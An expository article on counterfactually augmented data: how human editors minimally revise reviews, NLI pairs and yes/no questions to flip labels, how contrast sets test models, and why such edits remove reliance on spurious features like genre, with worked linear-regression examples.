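# Counterfactually Revised Examples as Training Data for Robust Models

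## What an edited example tells a model that a label does not

In counterfactual revision, a person takes a labeled training example, such as a film review marked negative, and changes as little of it as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The original is the seed example, the new version is its counterfactual revision, and together they form an edited pair. Researchers call a training set of these pairs counterfactually augmented data, or CAD. The name comes from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), for which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired crowd workers to do the editing.

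Training on counterfactually revised examples is meant to make models more robust. A model that classifies text well on data like its training data often does worse on text from another source, partly because it relies on words that merely tend to accompany a label. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by present standards and which researchers train further on a single task. The problem persists, and *CoBA* (2025) still counts these incidental correlations with labels, often at the level of single words, among the significant difficulties in training models on text.

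### One review, two labels

Suppose a reviewer writes "A dull horror film with wooden acting", and the label is negative. An editor who has to make the review positive, changing only what is necessary, writes "A gripping horror film with superb acting". The edit replaces "dull" and "wooden" but keeps "horror". Real pairs look much like this invented one. In one that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected, the editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8, but kept the reference to a sports movie.

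A label applies to a whole review and doesn't show which part of the review determines it. If the horror films in a training set mostly get bad reviews, "horror" predicts the negative label much as "dull" does, and minimising errors alone gives no basis for favouring one word over the other. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found this when they trained a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight, on reviews from the film site IMDb. "Horror" was among its strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among its strongest signs of a positive one. The strongest signs also included words with no bearing on quality, with "will", "my" and "has" on the positive side and "script" and "minutes" on the negative.

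Revised examples can rule out a classifier that relies on genre alone. Let *q* be +1 for praise and −1 for blame, let *g* be +1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film, and let a classifier call a review positive when *aq* + *bg* is above zero. If the training set contains only panned horror films and praised romances, *q* and *g* always agree, and any weights with *a* + *b* > 0 classify every review correctly. These include *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which use only genre. Classifying the revisions correctly, a praised horror film and a panned romance, also requires *a* − *b* > 0, so praise and blame must carry more weight than genre. A least-squares fit to equal numbers of the four kinds of review gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

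The same principle applies to real reviews, which have thousands of words and looser correlations. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a review containing "horror" is revised, the word stays and the label flips. Across the original and revised reviews, "horror" then appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps predict them. The same happens with "will" and "my", which editors didn't have to identify as a problem, only leave unchanged.

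### What makes a feature spurious

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a word, a phrase, a genre, or the length of the text. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) call a feature robust if its statistical relation to the label stays the same when the source of the data changes, and spurious if that relation can change. For example, "awful" predicts a negative review for both films and toasters, while "horror" weakly predicts the label for film reviews and doesn't predict it for toaster reviews. The usual measure of how much a model depends on spurious features is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source than the training data.

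This definition describes what happens to a spurious feature but does not explain why anyone should have distrusted it beforehand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton argue that ordinary statistical learning cannot explain this, since by its standard any feature that helps predict the label is a good one. They turn instead to causality, and call an association spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and no causal path runs between the feature and the label. The test is to imagine changing the feature. If the dull horror film became a dull western, the review would still be negative, so genre was spurious, whereas changing "dull" to "gripping" would put the label in doubt. The common cause could be a small budget, if a studio with little money chooses to make horror films and also makes them badly.

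Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton take inspiration from this idea but do not use its mathematics, because text does not come separated into a genre part and a sentiment part. The human editor separates them by knowing which words to change. In the later paper, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues offer two accounts of how the editor breaks the link between genre and label. If the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and marks it, the editor changes the words that affect the label. If the writer's opinion causes the words, the editor writes the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite and everything else the same.

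The causal and statistical tests of a feature can disagree, because a spurious feature can still be useful for prediction. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues give the example of a model that learns an association between genre and sentiment from book reviews. The model may fail on reviews of kitchen appliances but still perform well on reviews of audiobooks. A model that ignores the spurious feature should therefore do better than one that uses it only where the association no longer holds.

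### Three tasks

Sentiment analysis, used in the examples so far, is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. The standard training source in this literature is the IMDb dataset of 50,000 film reviews. Researchers use Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets as unfamiliar data.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or could be either true or false (neutral). For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". An editor changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which made it a contradiction. The example comes from SNLI, a dataset of roughly half a million pairs whose premises were originally photo captions. MNLI has the same three labels but takes its premises from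 a range of written and spoken sources, so it serves as unfamiliar test data for models trained on SNLI.

SNLI is also the best-known case of annotation artifacts, patterns that link inputs to labels because of how people wrote or labelled the data. For each premise, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label, and they fell into habits such as using a negation when they needed a contradiction. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 69% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

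An edit to the premise can change the label while leaving the hypothesis the same. One editor changed the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" to "An elderly person", and the label for the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" went from entailed to neutral. When the same hypothesis appears with different labels, a model can't get both right by relying only on the habits of the person who wrote it.

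The third task is answering yes/no questions about a passage. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. According to the paragraph, they reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost, so the answer is no. If the question is changed to whether they have ever *played* in the finals, the answer becomes yes. The people who asked these questions did not know the answers, which leaves less room for artifacts like those in SNLI. Models that see only the question do very poorly.

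A model can score well on BoolQ without reliably identifying what decides the answer. In *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), crowd workers made small changes to BoolQ questions, many of which reversed the answer. A RoBERTa model with near-human accuracy on the original questions lost 15% on the edited ones, which people found no harder. The workers had looked for edits that would leave such a model with low confidence in its answer, so the drop is larger than random small changes would cause.

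### Edits, highlights and written reasons

A natural way to explain why a review is negative is to describe what would have made it positive. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of explanation contrastive because it accounts for one outcome *instead of* another. An edited pair explains a label, as a person understands it, in the same way, by showing what would have to differ for the label to change. It does not explain how any particular model arrived at a prediction.

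Annotators can also explain a label without editing the example. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations, most of which contain either highlights or free text. A highlight is the set of words that an annotator marks as the reason for the label, without changing the text. A free-text explanation gives the reason in a sentence or two of the annotator's own words. For example, the premise that a race dog "runs on the track" contradicts the hypothesis that it "runs around his yard". A highlight would mark words like "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation in the dataset is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." An edit would move the dog in the hypothesis from the yard to the track, which would change the label from contradiction to entailment.

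A highlight can only mark words that are in the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that highlights therefore can't explain labels that depend on missing information. If a premise describes a man in white shorts and the hypothesis is that he is running on the sidewalk, the pair is neutral because the premise contains no information about running, so there are no words to highlight. An editor can supply that information by rewriting the premise so that the man is running on the sidewalk. Similarly, one IMDb editor reversed the claim that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" by writing that it "is supposed to be fantastic". A highlight would have marked "fantastic", which the edit left unchanged.

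Highlights are quicker to collect, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton concede, but harder to use, because a classifier takes in texts and labels, and marked words are neither. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways to use them. One trains a single model to predict the label and the marked words together. The other uses three models in sequence: one scores how much each word matters, one picks out words in agreement with the human highlights, and one predicts the label from those words alone.

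Highlighting helped with sentiment. With the first method and highlights on only a quarter of the training reviews, accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 78.1% to 85.3% for BERT and from 72.8% to 79.0% for ELECTRA, a similar model. On Yelp, ELECTRA gained more than five points and BERT gained nothing. Highlights did not reliably help with NLI, and ELECTRA's scores on MNLI fell. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators had marked about 80% of the distinct words in the NLI data at least once, compared with about 21% in the film reviews. "Amazing" is praise almost anywhere, whereas hardly any word signals entailment in general. The difficulty comes more from the task than from highlighting, and they also note that earlier work with edited NLI pairs had been no more successful.

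Written reasons can carry the most information, including facts that appear nowhere in the input, such as where race tracks usually are. They also differ most from ordinary training data. A model can learn to generate them, but a plain classifier has no way to use them. Their quality is also hard to control. Even after filtering removed formulaic answers from the NLI explanations, most of the rest still followed a small set of templates, though Wiegreffe and Marasović think some of that structure is natural to the task.

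An edited example is another text with a label, so it needs no special treatment in training. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues count this as its practical advantage over highlights, because training on edits is straightforward even for large pretrained models. Training does not require knowing which revision goes with which seed example. However, in *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals*, De Raedt, Godin and colleagues (2022) point to a method that uses this link as an additional signal.

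An edit gives a human reader only a limited explanation. The reader must still work out why the change mattered, and the edit shows one way of flipping the label when there may be many. Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that edits may be as hard to interpret as highlights for complex tasks. Edits can also help choose highlights, though. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a language model picks the three most important words in a film review, rewrites the review with minimal edits to flip its sentiment, and can then revise its choice of words based on the rewrite.

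### Edits that keep the label

Many edits used in training are meant to preserve the label, as when a program replaces words with synonyms, paraphrases a sentence or swaps one name for another. Some of this work is also called "counterfactual", which can be confusing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton describe a 2018 method in which a program changes the doctor's gender but not the lateness, turning "the doctor ran because he is late" into "the doctor ran because she is late", so that the training data no longer ties doctors to men.

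Label-preserving edits teach a model to ignore a difference, while counterfactual revisions teach it to respond to one. Someone who writes a program to swap genders must already suspect that gender is a problem. An editor who turns a bad review into a good one only needs to understand the review. The text left unchanged then appears with both labels, so it stops being a clue to the label, even if nobody had suspected it was one. These revisions require human labour. Khashabi and colleagues add that rule-based changes tend to be shallow and that models can easily learn to undo them. Their crowd workers could make edits that preserved the answer or changed it, so a single BoolQ question could have several variants, some answered yes and some no.

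Counterfactual revision does not protect a model from a spurious feature that changes along with the label. If editors make reviews longer whenever they make them more positive, the model can use length to predict sentiment. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers and are trained on comparisons between them. Its training data includes pairs in which an edit has made an answer better or worse in one respect, with the better version marked as preferred. Because such an edit may accidentally change other properties, the data also includes pairs that differ in ways irrelevant to the question, labeled as ties.

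## How people are asked to revise examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recruited their editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs there with an approval rate above 97%. They also ran pilots to set the pay and improve the instructions. Altogether 713 workers took part, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

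### Revising a film review

The researchers left out the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews to keep the editing manageable. They drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative, and gave each review to two workers. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite label became correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

Keeping a text coherent can conflict with changing as little as possible. Suppose a reviewer calls a film dull and adds, three sentences later, that half the audience left early. If an editor changes only "dull", the review contradicts itself. The editor has to revise every passage that reflects the verdict, so the minimal edit is larger when the reviewer returns to the verdict more often. The instructions didn't define a necessary change, so editors had to judge that for themselves.

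Over four weeks, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton read every revision. They rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. Changing more than necessary was not a reason for rejection. They approved no revision for 60 reviews. For each of the others, they picked one revision at random, which left 2,440 edited pairs: 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

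### Revising a premise or a hypothesis

NLI examples have two texts and three possible labels, so each one allows several revisions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI, 1,750 of them for training. In one job, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise in the same way. A complete set therefore has four revisions of the original pair.

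Three other workers then judged the label of each revised pair. The researchers accepted their judgment if all three agreed and otherwise decided themselves. They kept a seed example only if all four of its revisions were valid, so they discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had 6,664 revised pairs, half with new premises and half with new hypotheses, made from 1,666 seed examples.

Some labels remain debatable even after this check. One editor changed the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" so that the woman is reading something about scissors. The hypothesis is "A woman uses a tool", and the new label is contradiction. But a woman who is reading could also be using a tool, so neutral seems at least as defensible.

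In the pilots, workers spent about 5 minutes on each revised review and 4 minutes on each revised NLI sentence. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778 in all. At the pilot speeds, the pay for revisions comes to $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for sentences, both above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

### What the editors changed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton sorted the edits into common types. The table gives a selection, with labels in brackets for the NLI examples.

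| Text edited | Type of edit | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Inserting a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
| Review | Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" view, with "who are they kidding?" added |
| Review | Adding a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Review | Changing the rating | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |
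| Hypothesis | Removing a negation | "The man has no glasses" (contradiction) | "The man wears glasses" (entailment) |
| Hypothesis | Changing a number | "The lady has three children" (contradiction) | "The lady has many children" (entailment) |
| Premise | Substituting an entity | a man laughs in front of a grill (entailment) | a man laughs in front of a chair (neutral) |
| Premise | Adding indirect evidence | a man stands on a river bank (neutral) | he stands there "with only a camera" (contradiction) |

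The two premise edits make sense only alongside their hypotheses, that a man is outside and that he is fishing. Both edits depend on knowledge that is not in the text, namely that people usually grill outdoors and that nobody can fish with only a camera.

Many of the review edits add words and leave the original praise in place. After the sarcastic edit, "deep" and "realistic" appear in a negative review, and only the quotation marks and the aside show that the writer doesn't mean them. A model based on single words would learn little from this pair except that "deep" is an unreliable sign of sentiment.

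Most review edits are easier to learn from than NLI edits. When editors turned negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best". The NLI edits had no comparable vocabulary, and "man", "woman" and "sitting" were among both the words most often removed and those most often inserted. Katakkar and colleagues found the same difference between the tasks when annotators highlighted words.

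### How far two editors agree

Because two people revised each review, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton could compare their choices. They marked the positions in the original where each editor had replaced or inserted text. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions, *A* and *B*, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

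Two editors might revise the earlier invented review, "A dull horror film with wooden acting", differently. One replaces "dull" and "wooden". The other writes "A gripping horror film with wooden puppets", replacing "dull" and "acting". Together they change three positions, and both change one of these, "dull", so *J* is 33%.

For the real reviews, the similarity was 25.5% overall. It fell steadily with length, from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% for those of more than 300. If both editors change the same number of positions, a similarity of 25.5% means that each editor changed about 41% of the positions the other changed. For the longest reviews, the share is about 28%.

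The measure does not account for meaning. It treats two editors who replace the same word as agreeing fully, even if one writes "superb" and the other "passable". It can also give a score of zero to editors who reverse the same complaint, if one rewrites the verb and the other the adjective. The figures may therefore understate how often editors tried to change the same opinion, especially in long reviews, where an opinion can take up several sentences.

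Even so, agreement this low is a reason not to treat an edit as the only explanation for a label, because a second editor would often have changed other words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton suggest that comparing originals with revisions gives insight into which aspects of a text are causally relevant. This is more convincing for the whole dataset, where editors repeatedly remove "worst", than for any single review. The published pairs also don't show the disagreement, because they include only one revision of each review.

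### Contrast sets

Small edits can also test a model that was trained in the ordinary way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset builders also edit some of their test examples, usually to change the correct answer. The edited versions of a test example form its contrast set.

Test data normally comes from the same process as training data and has the same gaps. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in either set. A model that treats "cat" as evidence against entailment therefore loses almost no accuracy on the test set, and a larger test set collected in the same way would not reveal the problem. Slightly editing an existing example can create the missing case.

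A contrast set for an example *x* is a sample of inputs *x*′ within a small distance ε of *x*, each with its correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly, and Gardner and colleagues also require it to label the original correctly. Because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences, they rely on experts to judge what counts as a small change.

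"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends experts over crowd workers because it is hard to explain to an outsider exactly which abilities a dataset is meant to test. It also advises against showing editors a model's answers while they work, since the edits would be skewed toward that model's particular weaknesses. Adversarial examples, unlike contrast sets, are edits chosen because they make a model change its answer when the correct answer stays the same.

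Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Most edits took 1 to 3 minutes on average, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each. The table gives results for six of the datasets, using models that were among the best at the time.

| Dataset and task | Original test (%) | Contrast sets (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
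| IMDb: sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores are accuracies, except for DROP, whose score gives credit for partly correct answers. Differences between the rows are weak evidence of which tasks are harder, because the datasets, models and edits all vary.

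A consistency score can reveal parsing weaknesses that a standard benchmark misses. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". An expert changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such cases, although there were usually just two plausible answers. It mostly picked the same word whatever the rest of the phrase was. The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where such pairs of sentences are rare.

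To check whether the edited examples were harder than the originals, the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, leaving out whoever had written the examples. On IMDb, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's fell by 9.6, so difficulty explains little of the model's drop. On Quoref, which has questions about who or what a passage refers to, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so harder questions probably explain part of the model's drop there.

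A low score on a contrast set shows that a model hasn't learned the right rule near that example, but a high score can't show that it has, because nobody can write out every nearby case. It also matters who writes the edits. According to *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), models often did better on examples edited by GPT-4o than on the originals, which may mean that the edits were too easy to be a useful test.

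Researchers still test for consistency across related questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 350 families of logic questions, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Letting the smaller model reason before it answered raised its score to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's weakest category was nested negation, where it scored 50% without such reasoning.

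### Asking for varied edits

A drawback of asking people to change as little as possible is that most of each revision repeats the original. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, measured this repetition in the NLI pairs that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. They counted the distinct sequences of two, three and four words in the 8,300 originals and revisions, and found only about 70% as many as in an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples. They suggested that experts could guide crowd editors toward the particular shortcuts that a dataset should counter.

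Giving people text to edit changes how they write, even without such guidance. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had professional annotators write three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Some annotators started with empty text boxes, and others started with a copy of the premise or a similar sentence, which they could edit or delete. Starting from a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, and it produced hypotheses about 50% longer than those written from scratch. But annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise however they started, so typing probably wasn't what slowed them down.

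For *Learning from the Worst*, a project on hate speech, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 annotators, paid them £16 an hour and collected about 41,000 short texts over four rounds. Around 15,000 were edited versions of other entries, nearly all with the opposite label. The instructions explicitly asked annotators to vary the type of hate, its target and the method of editing. Annotators also had to write realistic text and make sure that the new label clearly applied. They were to make as few changes as these requirements allowed.

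Common edits included negating an attack, quoting it to comment on it, and redirecting it from a minority to the local council. In the second round, some annotators used templates, writing the same sentence many times and changing only the name of the group. They did this partly to cover more groups and partly to fool the target model efficiently. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates because a model learns such sentences quickly. Accuracy also dropped substantially on text by annotators whose work was absent from the training data, which suggests that even a small, well-trained team has writing habits.

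Another way to get variety is to prescribe the edits. To test whether models understand negation, *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) asked workers to write three edited versions of a Wikipedia passage containing a negated statement. The first paraphrased the statement, the second changed what the negation applied to, and the third removed the negation. For example, one passage said that alcohol sales, and even transporting alcohol outside the home, had become illegal. In the second version, sales were illegal but transport remained legal. Workers also changed other parts of the passage as needed to keep it consistent, then wrote questions and answered them for the original and all three edited versions.

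This took far more supervision than revising the film reviews did. The 36 workers had to pass a 12-question exam, earned $8 for a job of up to half an hour, and received more than 15 rounds of individual feedback over about seven months. Creative question writers got bonuses of $10 to $15. The resulting dataset has 14,182 questions. Removing the negation changed the answer in 77.7% of cases and changing its scope did so in 70.6%, so even prescribed edits don't guarantee a new label. The best model at the time answered 42% of the groups of related questions consistently, compared with 81% for people. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) still uses the dataset and reports both accuracy and group consistency on it.

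By 2024, variety had become a standard part of the instructions. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which covers 66 studies, lists it alongside minimal edits, fluency and task-specific rules. In question answering, for instance, an edited question must still have an answer in the passage.

### Interactive tools

In all these projects, people write their edits before anyone trains a model on them. Interactive tools instead retrain the model as people work, so that people can see what it has learned incorrectly. With the tool in *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (2024), an expert picks a data point on a plot and, instead of writing a revised example, draws an arrow in the direction in which the point's class would change. Training then rewards the model if its confidence in the original class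 falls along the arrow. This suits data that people can plot, but it is unclear what an arrow would mean for a film review.

In MOCHA, a tool for text, a language model drafts the edits and the user decides the labels. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues designed it for people who are still working out what their labels mean (*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, 2025). The user first labels a few sentences, and a simple classifier derives readable rules from them, such as that a restaurant review containing "delicious" or "good" is about the product. GPT-4o then looks for phrases that fit the rule but probably deserve another label, such as "good but overpriced", which is about price. It edits the original sentence to include the phrase, changing as little else as possible, and the user accepts or rejects the suggested label.

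Each of these edits deliberately targets a rule that the classifier currently relies on. In one session, the classifier had learned to treat "sister" as a sign of fear in stories. The participant labeled edited sentences that contained "sister" but expressed other emotions, and the classifier eventually switched to rules based on words like "frighten". Targeting a model's mistakes is sensible when the examples will train that same model, though Gardner and colleagues warn against building a test around one model's mistakes.

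Eighteen people tried three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. They labeled 85 items on average when the tool showed unchanged words in grey and new words in black, compared with about 70 in either version without this highlighting. Drafting edits from the classifier's rules did not speed up labeling on its own.

Adding the labeled edits to the training data raised the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.52 to 0.72, and scores improved for 16 of the 18 participants. The comparison favours the edits, though, because the classifier that used them also had more labeled examples. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not test whether the same number of ordinary sentences would have helped as much.

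The participants' judgments changed as well. Some relabeled the original sentence after an edit drew their attention to a part they had overlooked. Others used their first label as an anchor. One participant labeled an edited sentence "sad" and "fearful", but said that "sad" alone would have seemed right without the original in mind.

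## How training on edited pairs changes what a model relies on

Models usually train on the original and the revision in an edited pair as separate labeled examples, shuffled in with the rest. A word that editors leave alone, such as "horror", then occurs equally often with both labels, which removes the reason to give it any weight. Suppose 100 reviews in a training set contain the word and 80 of them are negative. A negative weight on the word helps a linear classifier because it moves 80 reviews toward the right label and only 20 toward the wrong one. Adding the 100 revisions, which keep the word but reverse the label, brings the totals to 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so the same weight now moves as many reviews toward the wrong label as toward the right one.

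Training on revisions alone would not have this effect, because 80 of the 100 revised horror reviews are positive and a classifier would learn the opposite association. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a linear classifier on the original reviews, on the revisions, and on both. Trained on originals, it correctly classified 80.0% of the original test reviews but only 51.0% of their revisions, about as good as guessing. Trained on revisions, it scored 91.2% on revisions and 58.3% on originals. Trained on both, it scored 87.3% on revisions and 83.7% on originals. BERT depended less on words like "horror". Even when trained only on originals, it correctly classified 82.2% of the revisions, perhaps because its pretraining had exposed it to text in which the same patterns don't hold.

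Revisions also weaken the hypothesis-only shortcut in NLI, because three of the five pairs in a complete set share one hypothesis but have three different labels. A classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 60.2% of SNLI test pairs correctly after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, 44.0% after training on 8,300 originals and revisions combined, and 32.4% after training on revisions alone. The last result is worse than always choosing the most common label.

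### Why a model uses genre at all

Balanced counts explain why "horror" loses its weight. They don't explain why a classifier that could see "dull" and "wooden" used "horror" in the first place. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues address this with a small linear model in which the label is a number, such as a star rating. In the film example, a hidden common cause *z*, say the budget, influences both the wording of the review, *x*₁, and the genre, *x*₂. The rating *y* depends only on the wording:

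*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁,  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂,  *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

Each *u* is independent random variation. Least-squares regression predicts *y* as *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error. The weight on genre is

*β*₂ = [Var(*x*₁) Cov(*x*₂, *y*) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) Cov(*x*₁, *y*)] / [Var(*x*₁) Var(*x*₂) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)²]

Var is variance and Cov is covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The first product in the numerator reflects how genre relates to the rating, and subtracting the second removes the part of that relation that wording accounts for.

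If *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z* and every *u* equal 1, then *x*₁ (wording) and *x*₂ (genre) each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with the rating is 2 for wording and 1 for genre. The numerator of genre's weight is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so regression gives genre no weight even though it is correlated with the rating. The weight on wording is 1.

Now suppose that the model sees the wording only with a random error of variance *s*. The variance of *x*₁ rises to 2 + *s*, the covariances stay the same, and the weights become

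*β*₁ = 3 / (3 + 2*s*),  *β*₂ = *s* / (3 + 2*s*)

At *s* = 0 the weights on wording and genre are 1 and 0, as before. At *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *s* = 3 both are one third. As the error grows without limit, the weight on wording approaches 0 and the weight on genre approaches 0.5. Genre becomes useful because, through the budget, it provides indirect evidence about wording that the model can't measure accurately.

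A model receives every word of a review, but Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents text imperfectly, and that this works like measurement error. For example, a model might not recognise that "will test your patience" is a complaint. If the film is a horror film, its genre then helps the model predict that the review is negative.

Adding error to the other feature, genre, has the opposite effect. With *s* = 1, an error of variance 3 lowers the weight on genre from 0.2 to 0.07 and raises the weight on wording from 0.6 to 0.64. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues derived a prediction about real text from this and tested it by replacing edited or unedited words with random ones.

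### What the edit does in the linear model

An editor who rewrites a review as instructed sets *x*₁ without regard to *z*. Horror films now get praise as often as criticism, so the covariance between wording and genre is zero. Because the rating depends only on wording, the covariance between genre and rating is zero too. Both products in the numerator of *β*₂ are therefore zero, whatever the value of *s*. Noise in the measurement of wording still reduces the weight on wording, but none of the lost weight shifts to genre. If the variance of *x*₁ stays at 2 and *s* is 1, for example, the weight on wording is 2/3.

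Ignoring genre makes the model slightly less accurate on the original kind of data. With *s* = 1, the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 give a mean squared error of 1.60 on unedited reviews, and the weights of 2/3 and 0 give 1.67. The error of the first pair rises to 1.72 on data from a source where budget and genre are unrelated, and to 1.92 where their relation is reversed (*c* = −1). The error of the second pair stays at 1.67 in both cases. In this example, training on edits adds 0.07 to the error on the original kind of data but prevents an increase of as much as 0.32 on data from other sources.

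Real revision differs slightly from choosing *x*₁ at random. As Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues describe it, each text ends up with two values of *x*₁, one from the dataset that fits the original label and one from the editor that doesn't.

### If the label comes before the text

In the model so far, the label is an annotator's judgment of a finished text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where the writer's opinion shapes the words. The budget *z* influences both the opinion *y* and a second hidden attribute, such as the genre. The opinion produces the wording *x*₁, and the genre produces words like "horror", *x*₂.

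With all coefficients and variances equal to 1, the weights are 5/(8 + 3*s*) on wording and (1 + *s*)/(8 + 3*s*) on genre words. Even without measurement error, genre words get a weight of 0.125, against 0.625 for wording, because wording is an imperfect sign of opinion. A polite reviewer may describe a film they hated in mild terms, and knowing the genre then helps in guessing what they thought. A better representation of the text would therefore not remove the reliance on genre, whereas under the annotator reading it would.

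Here the editor is given the opposite opinion and writes the review that would have followed from it. The assigned opinion no longer depends on the budget, so it does not covary with genre words. The wording does not covary with them either, so the weight on genre words is again zero.

Joshi and He also assume that the label produces the features, because they think most data for sentiment analysis and NLI arises that way. SNLI is a clear case, since its workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label.

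Causal direction matters more when there are no edits to learn from. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study how to train a model to ignore irrelevant changes without edited examples. They find that both the right training penalty and its guarantees on new data depend on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. In the linear model, good edits make it unnecessary to choose a penalty by causal direction, because the weight on genre is zero either way.

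### What the model assumes of the editor

Both readings assume that an editor can change everything about the text that bears on the label and nothing else. Joshi and He use a similar linear model to examine what happens when editors change only some of the relevant features.

Another assumption, easier to overlook, is that the new wording does not depend on *z*. Equal counts don't guarantee this. In the earlier coding, *q* is praise or blame and *g* is +1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film. Suppose that editors overdo the reversal, turning mild blame of a horror film (*q* = −1) into strong praise (*q* = +2), and mild praise of a romance (*q* = +1) into strong blame (*q* = −2). Each genre still appears equally often with both labels, yet a least-squares fit gives wording a weight of 0.67 and genre a weight of 0.33. In this data, horror reviews are worded more favorably than romance reviews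 with the same label, and the genre weight corrects for that difference.

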